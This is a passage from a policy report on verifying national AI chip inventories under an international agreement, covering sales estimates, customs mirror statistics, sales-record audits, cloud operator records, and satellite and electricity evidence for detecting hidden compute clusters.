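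Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running yet, and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. It measures H100e by 8-bit arithmetic, whereas Rahman used 16-bit, so a verifier would have to convert an inventory to the same basis as an estimate before comparing them.

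Intervals for totals can be narrower, because errors in separate estimates partly cancel. The interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11%. If the standard error for production in the imaginary country were 11% instead of 1%, the verifier would need about 360,000 missing chips out of a million to pass the same test.

Plausible hidden stocks are a smaller share of the world total than this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The interval for Google's TPUs alone is 1.4 million H100e wide, so even a hidden stock of 1 million H100s could fall within the uncertainty about one company's chips. Public estimates are good enough to expose an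 inventory that omits a third of a country's chips, but not one that omits 3%.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, makes a rough worldwide comparison between the number of AI chips produced and the number whose owners can be identified. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. According to the paper, much of the remaining 4.5 million could probably be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. The paper uses that figure as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

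The limit assumes that further tracing would account for about 3.5 million chips, which nobody has yet demonstrated. It also assumes that the production figure is right. If true production were 5% higher, there would be another million chips to find, and the largest possible cluster would double. The limit is still useful because it makes a secret cluster of several million chips implausible without secret factories or a large error in the production figures.

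### Comparing two countries' trade records

When a server crosses a border legally, both countries should have an official record of it. Mirror statistics compare what one country records as exports to a partner with what the partner records as imports from it. They are attractive for checking a treaty because a government that falsifies its own import figures can't alter the exporter's.

One country's export records rarely match another's import records, even when everyone is honest. Suppose country A records exports of 10,000 AI servers to country B in one year, and B records 7,600 imports from A. Three common causes explain most of the 2,400-server gap. 900 servers left A in December and reached B in January. Another 700 passed through a port in country C, and B's customs service recorded them as coming from there. B's importers declared 600 more under a general code for computer parts.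 That leaves 200 servers unexplained, or 1,600 chips at eight per server.

Comparing values instead of quantities is also difficult, because export statistics usually give the value of goods at the port of departure, while import statistics usually add freight and insurance. A shipment might therefore be recorded at $3 billion on departure and $3.1 billion on arrival even if both records are accurate.

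Broad product codes are probably the largest obstacle to tracking AI chips through customs records. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data website OEC, uses one customs code as a stand-in for AI chips and another for servers. The chip code covers processors and controllers of every kind, and countries imported $304 billion of them in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware over almost the same period was $38.9 billion. Most imports under that code must therefore be something other than Nvidia's AI chips, so tens of thousands of those chips could go missing without visibly changing the total.

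A chip's customs code also changes when a manufacturer puts it in a server. The chip may leave Taiwan as a processor, go into a server in Mexico and enter the United States as part of a computer, so anyone who adds up the shipments will count it twice. This route matters because Mexico supplied roughly a quarter of America's AI-related imports in 2025, according to a study reported in Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*. But the study defines AI-related goods broadly, and electrical equipment, cooling systems, networking components and special materials make up nearly half of the total.

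Economists have begun to publish on this trade, mainly to measure its growth. The Federal Reserve (2026) plotted worldwide AI-related imports beside data on known AI clusters, and warned that its figures for Chinese clusters should be treated as a lower bound. The OEC figures come from BACI, a database that reconciles the exporter's and importer's reports into one number for each trade flow. Reconciliation helps economists, but it removes the discrepancies between the two reports that a verifier would want to examine.

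The most relevant work so far is a database that Epoch AI launched in October 2026, which combines customs records with domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips have gone. Epoch estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The ownership estimate from six months earlier gave China just over 5%. The two figures for China measure location and ownership respectively and cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other. But a verifier checking whether China's inventory was complete would get very different answers depending on which figure they used.

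A government with access to individual export filings could do much better, because it could match a particular shipment to a particular import declaration instead of comparing two national totals. American exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can see these filings, as can the Census Bureau and the customs service, but the public can't. The filings show what has left the country, but not what is in a foreign data centre today.

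Trade statistics would miss some diversion even if they recorded every declared shipment correctly. Suppose a company legally exports 1,000 servers from country A to country B, and both countries record them correctly. A smuggler then ships them from B to country D, declared as air conditioners. The figures for A and B match, but B has no record of the servers leaving and D has none of them arriving. The loss would appear only in B's material balance, as imported servers that are no longer in its data centres or warehouses.

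### Auditing the sales records

A verifier with legal powers could skip these indirect methods and demand the sellers' records. Scher and colleagues propose this in their draft treaty, which sets a reporting threshold of 16 H100e. Owners would declare their clusters, and national authorities would obtain several years of sales records from chip designers, AI-chip startups and server manufacturers. The authorities would then look for buyers who bought more chips than they declared. If a company bought 2,000 H100s and declared 1,200, it would have to account for the other 800.

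National authorities would see the complete records, while international inspectors would check limited samples. Scher and colleagues think this would give some assurance against secret state projects, because even a classified programme has probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point. Under their timetable, authorities would start with the largest clusters, finding those above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. Finding the smallest covered clusters would take two years.

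They rate sales tracking as very useful to national authorities for clusters of 1,000 H100e or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. For international verification, they rate it very useful even for clusters as small as 16 H100e. This is odd, since international inspectors would see less of the same records.

A small random sample can still detect hidden chips. If 3% of the chips in the production records are hidden, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.97^100). If 0.5% are hidden, the sample has to be about 600 for the same chance. In the imaginary country, 0.5% would be 5,000 hidden chips out of a million, far fewer than the 45,000 the material balance needed to detect a gap. Sampling can detect a smaller number because it follows particular chips instead of subtracting one large, uncertain total from another.

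To test completeness, inspectors have to pick chips from the production or sales records and look for them in the registry. A sample drawn from the registry would test only whether its existing entries are correct.

Including a hidden chip in the sample doesn't expose it, however. Someone still has to find out where each chip went. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor might do this for an exported chip:

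1. Compare the licence with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of intended use, checking the parties, quantities and destinations.
2. Match these with the carrier's tracking data and the air waybill or bill of lading, which describes the goods and names the parties to the shipment.
3. Check the receiving warehouse's records to confirm that the same quantity arrived.

They rate the effectiveness of such checks as low. Documents can be forged, companies can hide behind complicated ownership, and tracing a chip through foreign resellers may be impractical unless governments cooperate. They conclude that the method is mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't sell directly to banned customers. A treaty could provide that cooperation, but it would not prevent forgery.

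Some chips may also be untraceable only because a reseller has closed or lost its files. If this were true of 5% of honestly owned chips, a sample of 600 would contain about 30 of them and perhaps three hidden chips, and the paperwork might not show which were which.

Companies would object to opening their books, because sales records reveal prices, customers and expansion plans. The United States keeps export filings confidential for commercial as well as security reasons. Inspectors would learn less confidential information if they saw only a sample of the records, but a dishonest company or government could then remove incriminating sales before the inspectors chose the sample. One safeguard would be to make the company submit a cryptographic digest of its full ledger in advance, a short code that would no longer match the ledger if anyone changed an entry. The inspectors could also check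 that the ledger's total agreed with the factory's count of finished chips.

Chips sold before the audited period are a lesser concern because the industry has grown so fast that they are a small part of the total. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from AI computing hardware in the year to January 2023 and about $252 billion in the following 33 months. The older chips are also slower. They could have changed hands several times, and their sellers may have thrown the records away. This matters most if the threshold is as low as 16 H100e, because about six old eight-chip servers could come close to it.

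American export rules already require more of these records. A rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. If the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter can report the shipments monthly instead. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

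Sales records are least helpful where the state under inspection also controls the chipmaker. Scher and colleagues list Huawei among the companies whose records authorities should obtain, but a foreign verifier would have little to check them against. You and colleagues report that the Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. They suspect that the lower figure may include only chips made entirely within China. Even if that explains the difference, outsiders who disagree this much about what to count can't tell whether an inventory is missing 50,000 chips.

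ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two methods. One article tried to add up every chip China had obtained by any means, and a companion piece estimated how much capacity Chinese developers would need to train and run their models. The second method doesn't depend on Huawei's figures, but it would miss an unused stockpile.

A verifier could also look further up the supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide registry of chip production and sales, along with tracking of the tools and components that a secret factory would need. This approach would have worked well for Huawei until recently, because Huawei relied on TSMC dies and imported memory, and its foreign suppliers had records of what it received. The November rule should create more such records, because it ends a system that let foundries and packaging firms certify advanced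 chips for Chinese designers themselves, without a licence. As Chinese factories make more dies and memory themselves, foreign suppliers will have fewer records that could reveal how many chips Huawei has made.

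## Records of cloud providers and data-centre operators

A seller's records show who bought a chip, but the buyer may have since moved, resold or rented it out. The company that runs the chip has newer records because it has to bill customers, repair machines and pay for electricity. A verifier can search these records for chips missing from the registry.

### What operators record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the data that cloud providers already collect, based on the providers' privacy policies and conversations with them. Providers record who each customer is, which hardware it ordered and how many hours it used. They also monitor each cluster's power consumption and network traffic. The table also lists the records that operators keep for maintenance, insurance and tax.

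| Record | What it can confirm | Who else has a related record |
|---|---|---|
| Asset log | The serial number, model and rack of each chip | The seller |
| Maintenance log | That a particular chip was on site when it broke | The manufacturer, if it did the repair |
| Network inventory | Which machines are connected, and when each last replied | Usually nobody |
| Customer contracts | How much capacity the operator promised, and to whom | The customer |
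| Bills to customers | The hardware and hours that each customer paid for | The customer |
| Scheduling log | Which chips ran which job, and when | Usually nobody |
| Power bills | How much electricity the site used | The electricity supplier |
| Insurance schedule | The value and address of the equipment | The insurer |
| Depreciation schedule | What the equipment cost, and when the company bought it | The company's auditor and the tax authority |

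Only the logs and the network inventory cover individual machines. The other records are mostly in money, hours or kilowatt-hours, which a verifier has to convert into chips. Estimates from power bills, for example, can be rough. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and of the newer B200 as 1,000 watts. According to Epoch AI, a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A site that draws 14 megawatts could therefore have 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, or a different number if the chips don't run at their rated power.

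### Business records and the registry return

An owner that hides 1,000 chips from a regulator still has reasons to disclose them to insurers, tax authorities and lenders. It can't claim for fire damage to machines the insurer didn't know about, and it may pay more tax if it leaves their cost out of its accounts. It may also want to use the chips as collateral for a loan, as companies do with clusters. Hiding the chips from everyone would cost the owner money, so a verifier has a fair chance of finding them in a record made for another purpose.

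The comparison is much less useful if both records come from the same file. Suppose an asset manager deletes 200 chips from the asset log in December. In January the company uses that log to prepare both its registry return and its insurance schedule. The two documents agree, but both omit the 200 chips. The manufacturer's repair invoices would still list any of them that had broken down. A verifier therefore needs to know who entered each figure and where that person got it. At a small company, one person may keep the log, deal with the insurer and file the return.

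Heim and colleagues consider it highly difficult or impossible for customers to deceive their provider by altering billing data about hardware and hours. But a provider that wants to deceive a regulator controls the billing system, so the verifier would need the customers' copies of the bills.

### One chip, four companies

Up to four companies may have grounds to report the same chip. The owner paid for it, and may be an investment company that never handles it. The facility operator supplies the building, power and cooling. The cloud provider runs the machines and rents out their capacity, and the tenant is the customer whose work runs on them. A large technology company can be all four, while an AI start-up may be only a tenant.

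Suppose a leasing company owns 10,000 H100s. A cloud provider leases them, installs them in a rented data-centre hall and rents them all to an AI developer. A regulator asks every company how many AI chips it "has". The leasing company, the cloud provider and the developer each answer 10,000, so the regulator's total is 30,000. The hall's operator reports none, because it knows how much power its customer draws but not what is in the racks.

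The regulator can correct the total as follows:

1. It compares the serial numbers from the leasing company and the cloud provider, and finds the same 10,000 on both lists.
2. The developer has no serial numbers, because it uses the chips over a network. But its contract names a cluster of 1,250 eight-chip servers, and the cloud provider's asset log gives the serial numbers in that cluster.
3. The regulator keeps one entry for each chip, with separate fields for the owner, site, cloud provider and tenant.

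Dividing 30,000 by three would have given the same answer, but only because the lists were identical. If the leasing company and the cloud provider had only 9,600 serial numbers in common, each would list 400 chips that the other did not, and there would be 10,400 chips in all. The 400 that only the cloud provider listed might belong to a second owner who had declared nothing.

The largest users of AI chips commonly rent them. Epoch AI's estimates count chips by owner, so they assign a rented chip to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the computing capacity they use, so an inventory by owner would list very little of it under their names. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, so the neocloud, Microsoft and the customer could all report the same chip.

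A completeness test is safer if it counts chips by owner rather than by user, because a chip in a warehouse has no user. The rules would still have to specify who reports a chip with several owners. Epoch AI notes that outside investors or developers jointly own some of xAI's data centres, often through a separate company set up for the purpose.

### Reconciling chips and hours

A verifier can also check whether an operator's chips could have done the work the operator sold. The unit is the chip-hour, one chip available or in use for one hour. The table covers a 30-day month at an imaginary cloud provider, or 720 hours for each chip.

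| Step | Amount | What a surplus could mean | What a shortfall could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips listed in the registry, compared with the asset log | 10,000 | Duplicate entries, or chips that the provider has scrapped | Unlisted chips |
| Chips installed, compared with chips listed | 9,500 | Unlisted chips, or chips that belong to a customer | Chips in storage or under repair, or chips that have left the site |
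| Chip-hours available, compared with 720 for each installed chip | 6,500,000 | Unlisted chips, or one chip logged twice | Maintenance and breakdowns, or missing chips |
| Chip-hours sold or used internally, compared with those available | 5,800,000 | Unlisted chips, or capacity rented from another provider | Weak demand, or work that nobody recorded |
| Chip-hours that monitoring software recorded as idle, compared with the remainder | 700,000 | Customers who paid for time they did not use | Work that nobody recorded |

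In this example, the 9,500 installed chips could have supplied 6,840,000 chip-hours. Maintenance and breakdowns took up 340,000 of them, and the remaining 6.5 million match the total hours sold, used internally and idle.

The clearest sign of unlisted chips would be more work than the listed ones could do. If the provider had sold 7,560,000 chip-hours, it would have needed at least 10,500 chips, 500 more than it listed. The verifier would first have to rule out that the provider had rented capacity from another company, or had divided chips among several customers and billed them more than once.

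Idle time makes this test less sensitive. Suppose the provider also had 900 unlisted chips, which ran all month and added 648,000 hours to its sales. The total would be 6,448,000 hours, still less than the 6.5 million available from the installed chips on the list. To find the 900, the verifier would have to match the bills with the scheduling log to see which chips ran each job.

The distribution of idle hours matters too. If 700,000 idle hours were spread evenly, each installed chip would have been idle for about 74 hours in the month, which could be ordinary gaps between jobs. The same total could come from 972 chips that were idle all month. An inspector should check that those chips are still on site, because someone may have diverted them abroad.

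None of these steps would reveal a chip that the provider had left out of every log and never rented out.

### The proposal to use providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues propose making cloud providers intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Their proposal builds on a 2023 paper by Egan and Heim about identifying customers who use large amounts of computing capacity. They compare cloud providers to banks, which have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of transactions. Each provider serves many AI companies, so a regulator could oversee many developers through a few providers.

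Under the proposal, providers would protect AI models from theft, keep records, check what their largest customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. For each check, a provider would multiply the computing power of the rented cluster by the time the customer had it, which gives an upper limit on the size of any single training run there. Interviews with six commercial providers suggested that many already collect the more detailed technical data that would help distinguish training from other work.

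Heim and colleagues call their proposal a conceptual model rather than a finished policy, and they leave most of the international legal questions open. They designed it to oversee the development and use of advanced AI, not to count chips, so a provider could report every large customer accurately and still omit 2,000 chips in its warehouse.

### Customer-identification rules in December 2026

The US Commerce Department proposed customer-identification rules for cloud computing in January 2024. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) explains that American providers would have to identify the beneficial owner of every account (the person who ultimately controls it) and make sure their foreign resellers met the same standards. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on an executive order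 that was revoked in January 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, relies on export controls instead. Besides the licences for Malaysia and four other countries, it requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this amount equals about 750 H100s.

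Exporters must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide it, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of these checks. This helps a verifier because a second company then holds some information about the data centre's customers.

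Operators also have new reasons to measure the computing capacity they rent out. If a data centre starts to provide a restricted company with more than the permitted amount, the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that companies will need a reliable way to measure the capacity they provide across all their customers. They may also need to know who their customers' customers are, but existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. Data centres that already provide restricted companies with more than the permitted amount have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

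The rule does not require operators to declare their total number of chips. An operator with 50,000 H100s and no restricted customers could pass every customer check without disclosing that number. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency used to say that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity. The agency also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

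The Bureau of Industry and Security considers who uses AI chips as well as who owns them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau says an older rule already covers exports on behalf of a restricted company, including a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's capacity. A registry that recorded only owners would be little help in enforcing that rule.

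Malaysia is planning something closer to an inventory. Tom's Hardware reports that operators would have to disclose how many GPUs they import, how much power they use, where their facilities are and who their largest customers are. But the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has said the requirement will apply only to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The inventory could therefore be complete under Malaysia's rules and still omit any number of other chips. The Digital Ministry expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027.

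"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Malaysia's Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of the importers so that Malaysia can enter them in a registry and monitor whether the chips leave the country.

His statements about whether chips have left Malaysia are hard to reconcile. According to Tom's Hardware, he acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. But on 18 November he said Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of illegal re-exports by tenants, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

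Comparing declared imports with power bills could help settle such cases. A tenant that had imported 10,000 H100s but used only 2 megawatts would need to explain why its power use was so low, although the chips might be waiting for installation, which can take weeks or months.

The European Union collects data on power rather than chips. Heim and colleagues note that data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have to report their energy performance. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 500 kilowatts could power about 700 of them, or fewer once the rest of the server is included. Many clusters above a 16 H100e threshold could therefore be too small to report.

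### Secrecy, weak records and private clusters

Many operators have promised their customers confidentiality. According to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research cited by The Jakarta Post, most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements, and companies that supply only the building may know little about who ultimately uses the chips. He recommends a confidential reporting system that would let the authorities identify the affected facilities without exposing commercial information.

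Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could receive aggregate, anonymous figures and request the detailed records only when they need them. This would protect customers, but a regulator who received only totals could not tell that the three reports of 10,000 chips covered the same chips.

An independent auditor could instead compare the operator's full records with the registry and tell the regulator only how many chips were in the records but not in the registry. The auditor would have to choose which records to examine and get copies from insurers, customers and repair firms, since an operator could supply an edited log. Rival governments would also have to agree on the auditor, but each would suspect the other's choice, and neither would readily give a foreign auditor access to military customers' contracts.

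Providers may also give false information to protect a valuable client. The American presumption of knowledge discourages data centres from refusing to answer, but it doesn't expose false answers. The client's payments and invoices might expose them, unless the client took part in the deception.

Small providers are numerous, and their records may be sparse. Epoch AI names four major neoclouds and says there are at least dozens more. A company with three eight-chip servers would exceed a threshold of 16 H100s, but it may have no scheduling log and track its assets only in a spreadsheet. Gaps in such records may well be honest mistakes, so a verifier would have to follow up many false alarms to find a few hidden chips.

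Private clusters are the hardest case because they have no outside customers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that use their own chips, so that nobody could avoid the duties by calling the use internal. But there would be no customer bills to check against the owner's account. A private company would still leave records with its insurer, lenders, tax authority and electricity supplier. A government with a secret cluster needs no insurance or loan and can keep the cost out of its published accounts. It still needs electricity, but it may own the supplier.

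## Satellite images and electricity data

Even if an owner keeps a cluster out of all records, it still needs a building, a power supply and cooling. Outsiders can observe some of this without the owner's permission, even if a government controls all the records. Estimating the number of chips from a picture of the building is harder.

### From an image to a chip count

The most detailed public procedure is in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute compiles its data on large AI data centres. Its researchers often start with a company announcement, news report or permit, and turn to satellite images once they have a rough location. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

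Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. The researchers date the construction using free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, which show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. Each Sentinel-2 pixel is ten metres wide, so counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a commercial image with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

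The fans matter because almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's cooling capacity depends on its type, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans. Two formulas then lead to the chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (rated power per chip × server and network overhead)

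IT power is the electricity for the computers alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimates the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow given in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 MW.

Suppose another large cloud company has an identical building. Outsiders know that it uses Nvidia chips, but not whether they are H100s or B200s. The table shows each step of the estimate, from the fans to the chips, with B200s as the central assumption.

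| Step | Central estimate | Range | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers in the image | 7 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Cooling capacity | 210 MW | 178–273 MW | 1.5 |
| IT power | 191 MW | 149–273 MW | 1.8 |
| Number of chips | 110,000 | 85,000–224,000 | 2.6 |
| Computing capacity | 253,000 H100e | 122,000–361,000 H100e | 3.0 |

The range for cooling capacity comes from Epoch AI's own checks, in which the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. The next row uses a cooling overhead between 1.0 and 1.2 because cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total power, which is about 1.2 times IT power at a large cloud company's site. For the chips, the example multiplies the rated powers given earlier (700 watts for an H100, 1,000 for a B200) by 1.74, an overhead Epoch AI derived from an Nvidia GB200 rack.

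The lowest chip count does not give the lowest computing capacity, since a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e.

The true uncertainty may be larger than the table suggests, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference values. Based on product specifications, the cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which here means between 137 and 268 MW. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause even larger errors. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

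Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. A verifier could seldom expect so many sources if a country wanted to hide the site.

If the company in the example had declared 50,000 H100e for its building, the image would be good evidence that the figure was far too low. If it had declared 250,000 but left out another 5,000 H100s, the image would not reveal the omission, because those chips would draw only about 6 MW, or 3% of the building's IT power.

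It is also hard to detect from outside when a site changes its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the whole Omaha site has an IT power of 237 MW and a capacity of about 199,000 H100e. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028, power will rise by two-thirds, to 395 MW, while computing capacity will rise to about four and a half times its current level, or 904,000 H100e. Most of the growth in capacity would come from better chips, which look no different in satellite images.

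When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers them from its estimates of what the owner has bought. The chip count is then not independent of the sales figures, as with Amazon's sales total. A verifier would therefore do better to compare sales records with the estimate of IT power.

### How much of the world's computing the images cover

In November 2025, Epoch AI's data set covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The data set now includes 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts.

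The 15% partly reflects what Epoch AI chooses to look for, and doesn't show that owners had hidden the other 85%. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly covers the United States, and generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. The data set began with little more than a dozen sites, and its coverage tripled in about a year while the world's stock of chips kept growing. A small research institute could not have done that if most of the missing sites had been well hidden.

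The same reasoning applies to the 54% still missing, much of which may be in plain view at sites that nobody has examined, including many below 100 MW. Some may be at deliberately concealed sites, and the coverage figure doesn't distinguish between the two. A verifier would learn more from a blind test in which analysts search a region where the verifier already knows every data centre, and the verifier counts how many they find unaided. Even this test would only measure how well analysts find ordinary sites, and their success rate for concealed sites would remain unknown.

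### Comparing images with what companies say

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses two data centres to examine what ordinary daylight images can show. The company Khazna is building one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and the other is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee.

For Ajman, the study compared free images from May 2024 to November 2025 with Khazna's announcements. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the study notes. Khazna originally planned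 to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but it later announced December 2026 for the first phase.

At Colossus, the study identified three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the 150 MW substation, so the study inferred that it had the same capacity, which matched the utility's later plans. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

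Images also exposed a breach of the site's permits. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

Both cases concern sites whose location was already public, so they are good evidence that images can check a declaration, but not that images can find an undeclared site. According to the study, daylight images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Images are much better for tracking construction, when the changes are large and the foundations may even show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. Satellite companies keep old images, so a verifier who became suspicious of a finished building could look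 back at how it was built.

### Power supplies, meters and heat

Developers have to request a large power supply well before the chips arrive, so grid-connection requests can reveal a site before there is anything to photograph. But a request shows only what someone hopes to build, and it can be hard to tell who made it. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that the United States has no downloadable public queue of data-centre projects, and that developers often use obscure holding companies. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. A national regulator could demand the real names, but a foreign verifier would probably have to guess.

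A substation's capacity is an upper limit on the power the grid can deliver to a site, but it can exceed current demand if the owner sized it for halls that do not exist yet. Epoch AI warns that backup generator capacity at the largest AI data centres is increasingly well below the site's peak demand, so estimates based on generators can be too low.

Meter readings are better evidence of what is running now, but they need converting to estimate a site's capacity. Data centres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a site that averages 100 MW could have a capacity of 125 to 167 MW.

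A meter also does not show what the electricity is for. Data centres use about as much electricity at night as during the day, but so do many other customers. *How to Catch a GPU* lists cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, and cites an American count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. Smaller sites are even harder to tell apart. A cluster of 1,000 H100e draws about 1 MW, similar to a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. A cluster of 100 H100e draws about 100 kW, similar to millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone.

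Even a confirmed data centre may have no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to computing other than AI. AI's share has surely grown since then, but a verifier would still have to rule out many ordinary data centres.

Thermal images can show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data-centre building in Vineland that had a reported start date of October 2025. All the cooling units were installed on the roof but were cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating. An estimate based only on the number of fans would have attributed tens of thousands of chips to it. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so its account is partly an advertisement, but cold cooling units would be hard to explain if the building were running.

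Unlike drones, thermal satellites do not need access to a country's airspace, which its government can refuse. They are also improving. The Federation of American Scientists says the company SatVu launched one in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, and suggests testing such images on data centres. But a thermal image cannot show whether heat comes from AI chips or something else, just as a meter cannot show what is using the electricity.

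An owner can weaken all this evidence by generating power on site. The utility then has no readings to share, although turbines and their exhaust stacks may be visible from above. Chips at a shared industrial site are harder to detect because the site's other work already explains its power lines, transformers and waste heat. If a smelter uses 500 MW, 5,000 H100s in one of its sheds would add only about 1%. An inspector might find them in an afternoon, but the extra electricity use probably wouldn't prompt an inspection.

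### Can a large site stay hidden?

Scher and colleagues, in their draft treaty, are fairly confident that a large data centre can't be hidden. They say a data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a large footprint, a substation and a distinctive thermal signature. Its transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. An owner could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would also be visible. They think it unlikely that any large data centre runs on buried lines today. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to catch data centres disguised as industrial sites.

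Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* likewise argues that the massive chillers a large site needs are hard to hide. Cooling equipment also looks out of place on a small building. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 10,000 H100e fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

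The paper also cites a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed all four smaller ones. This is the best available evidence of a minimum size for detection, but it comes from one test on sites that nobody had tried to hide.

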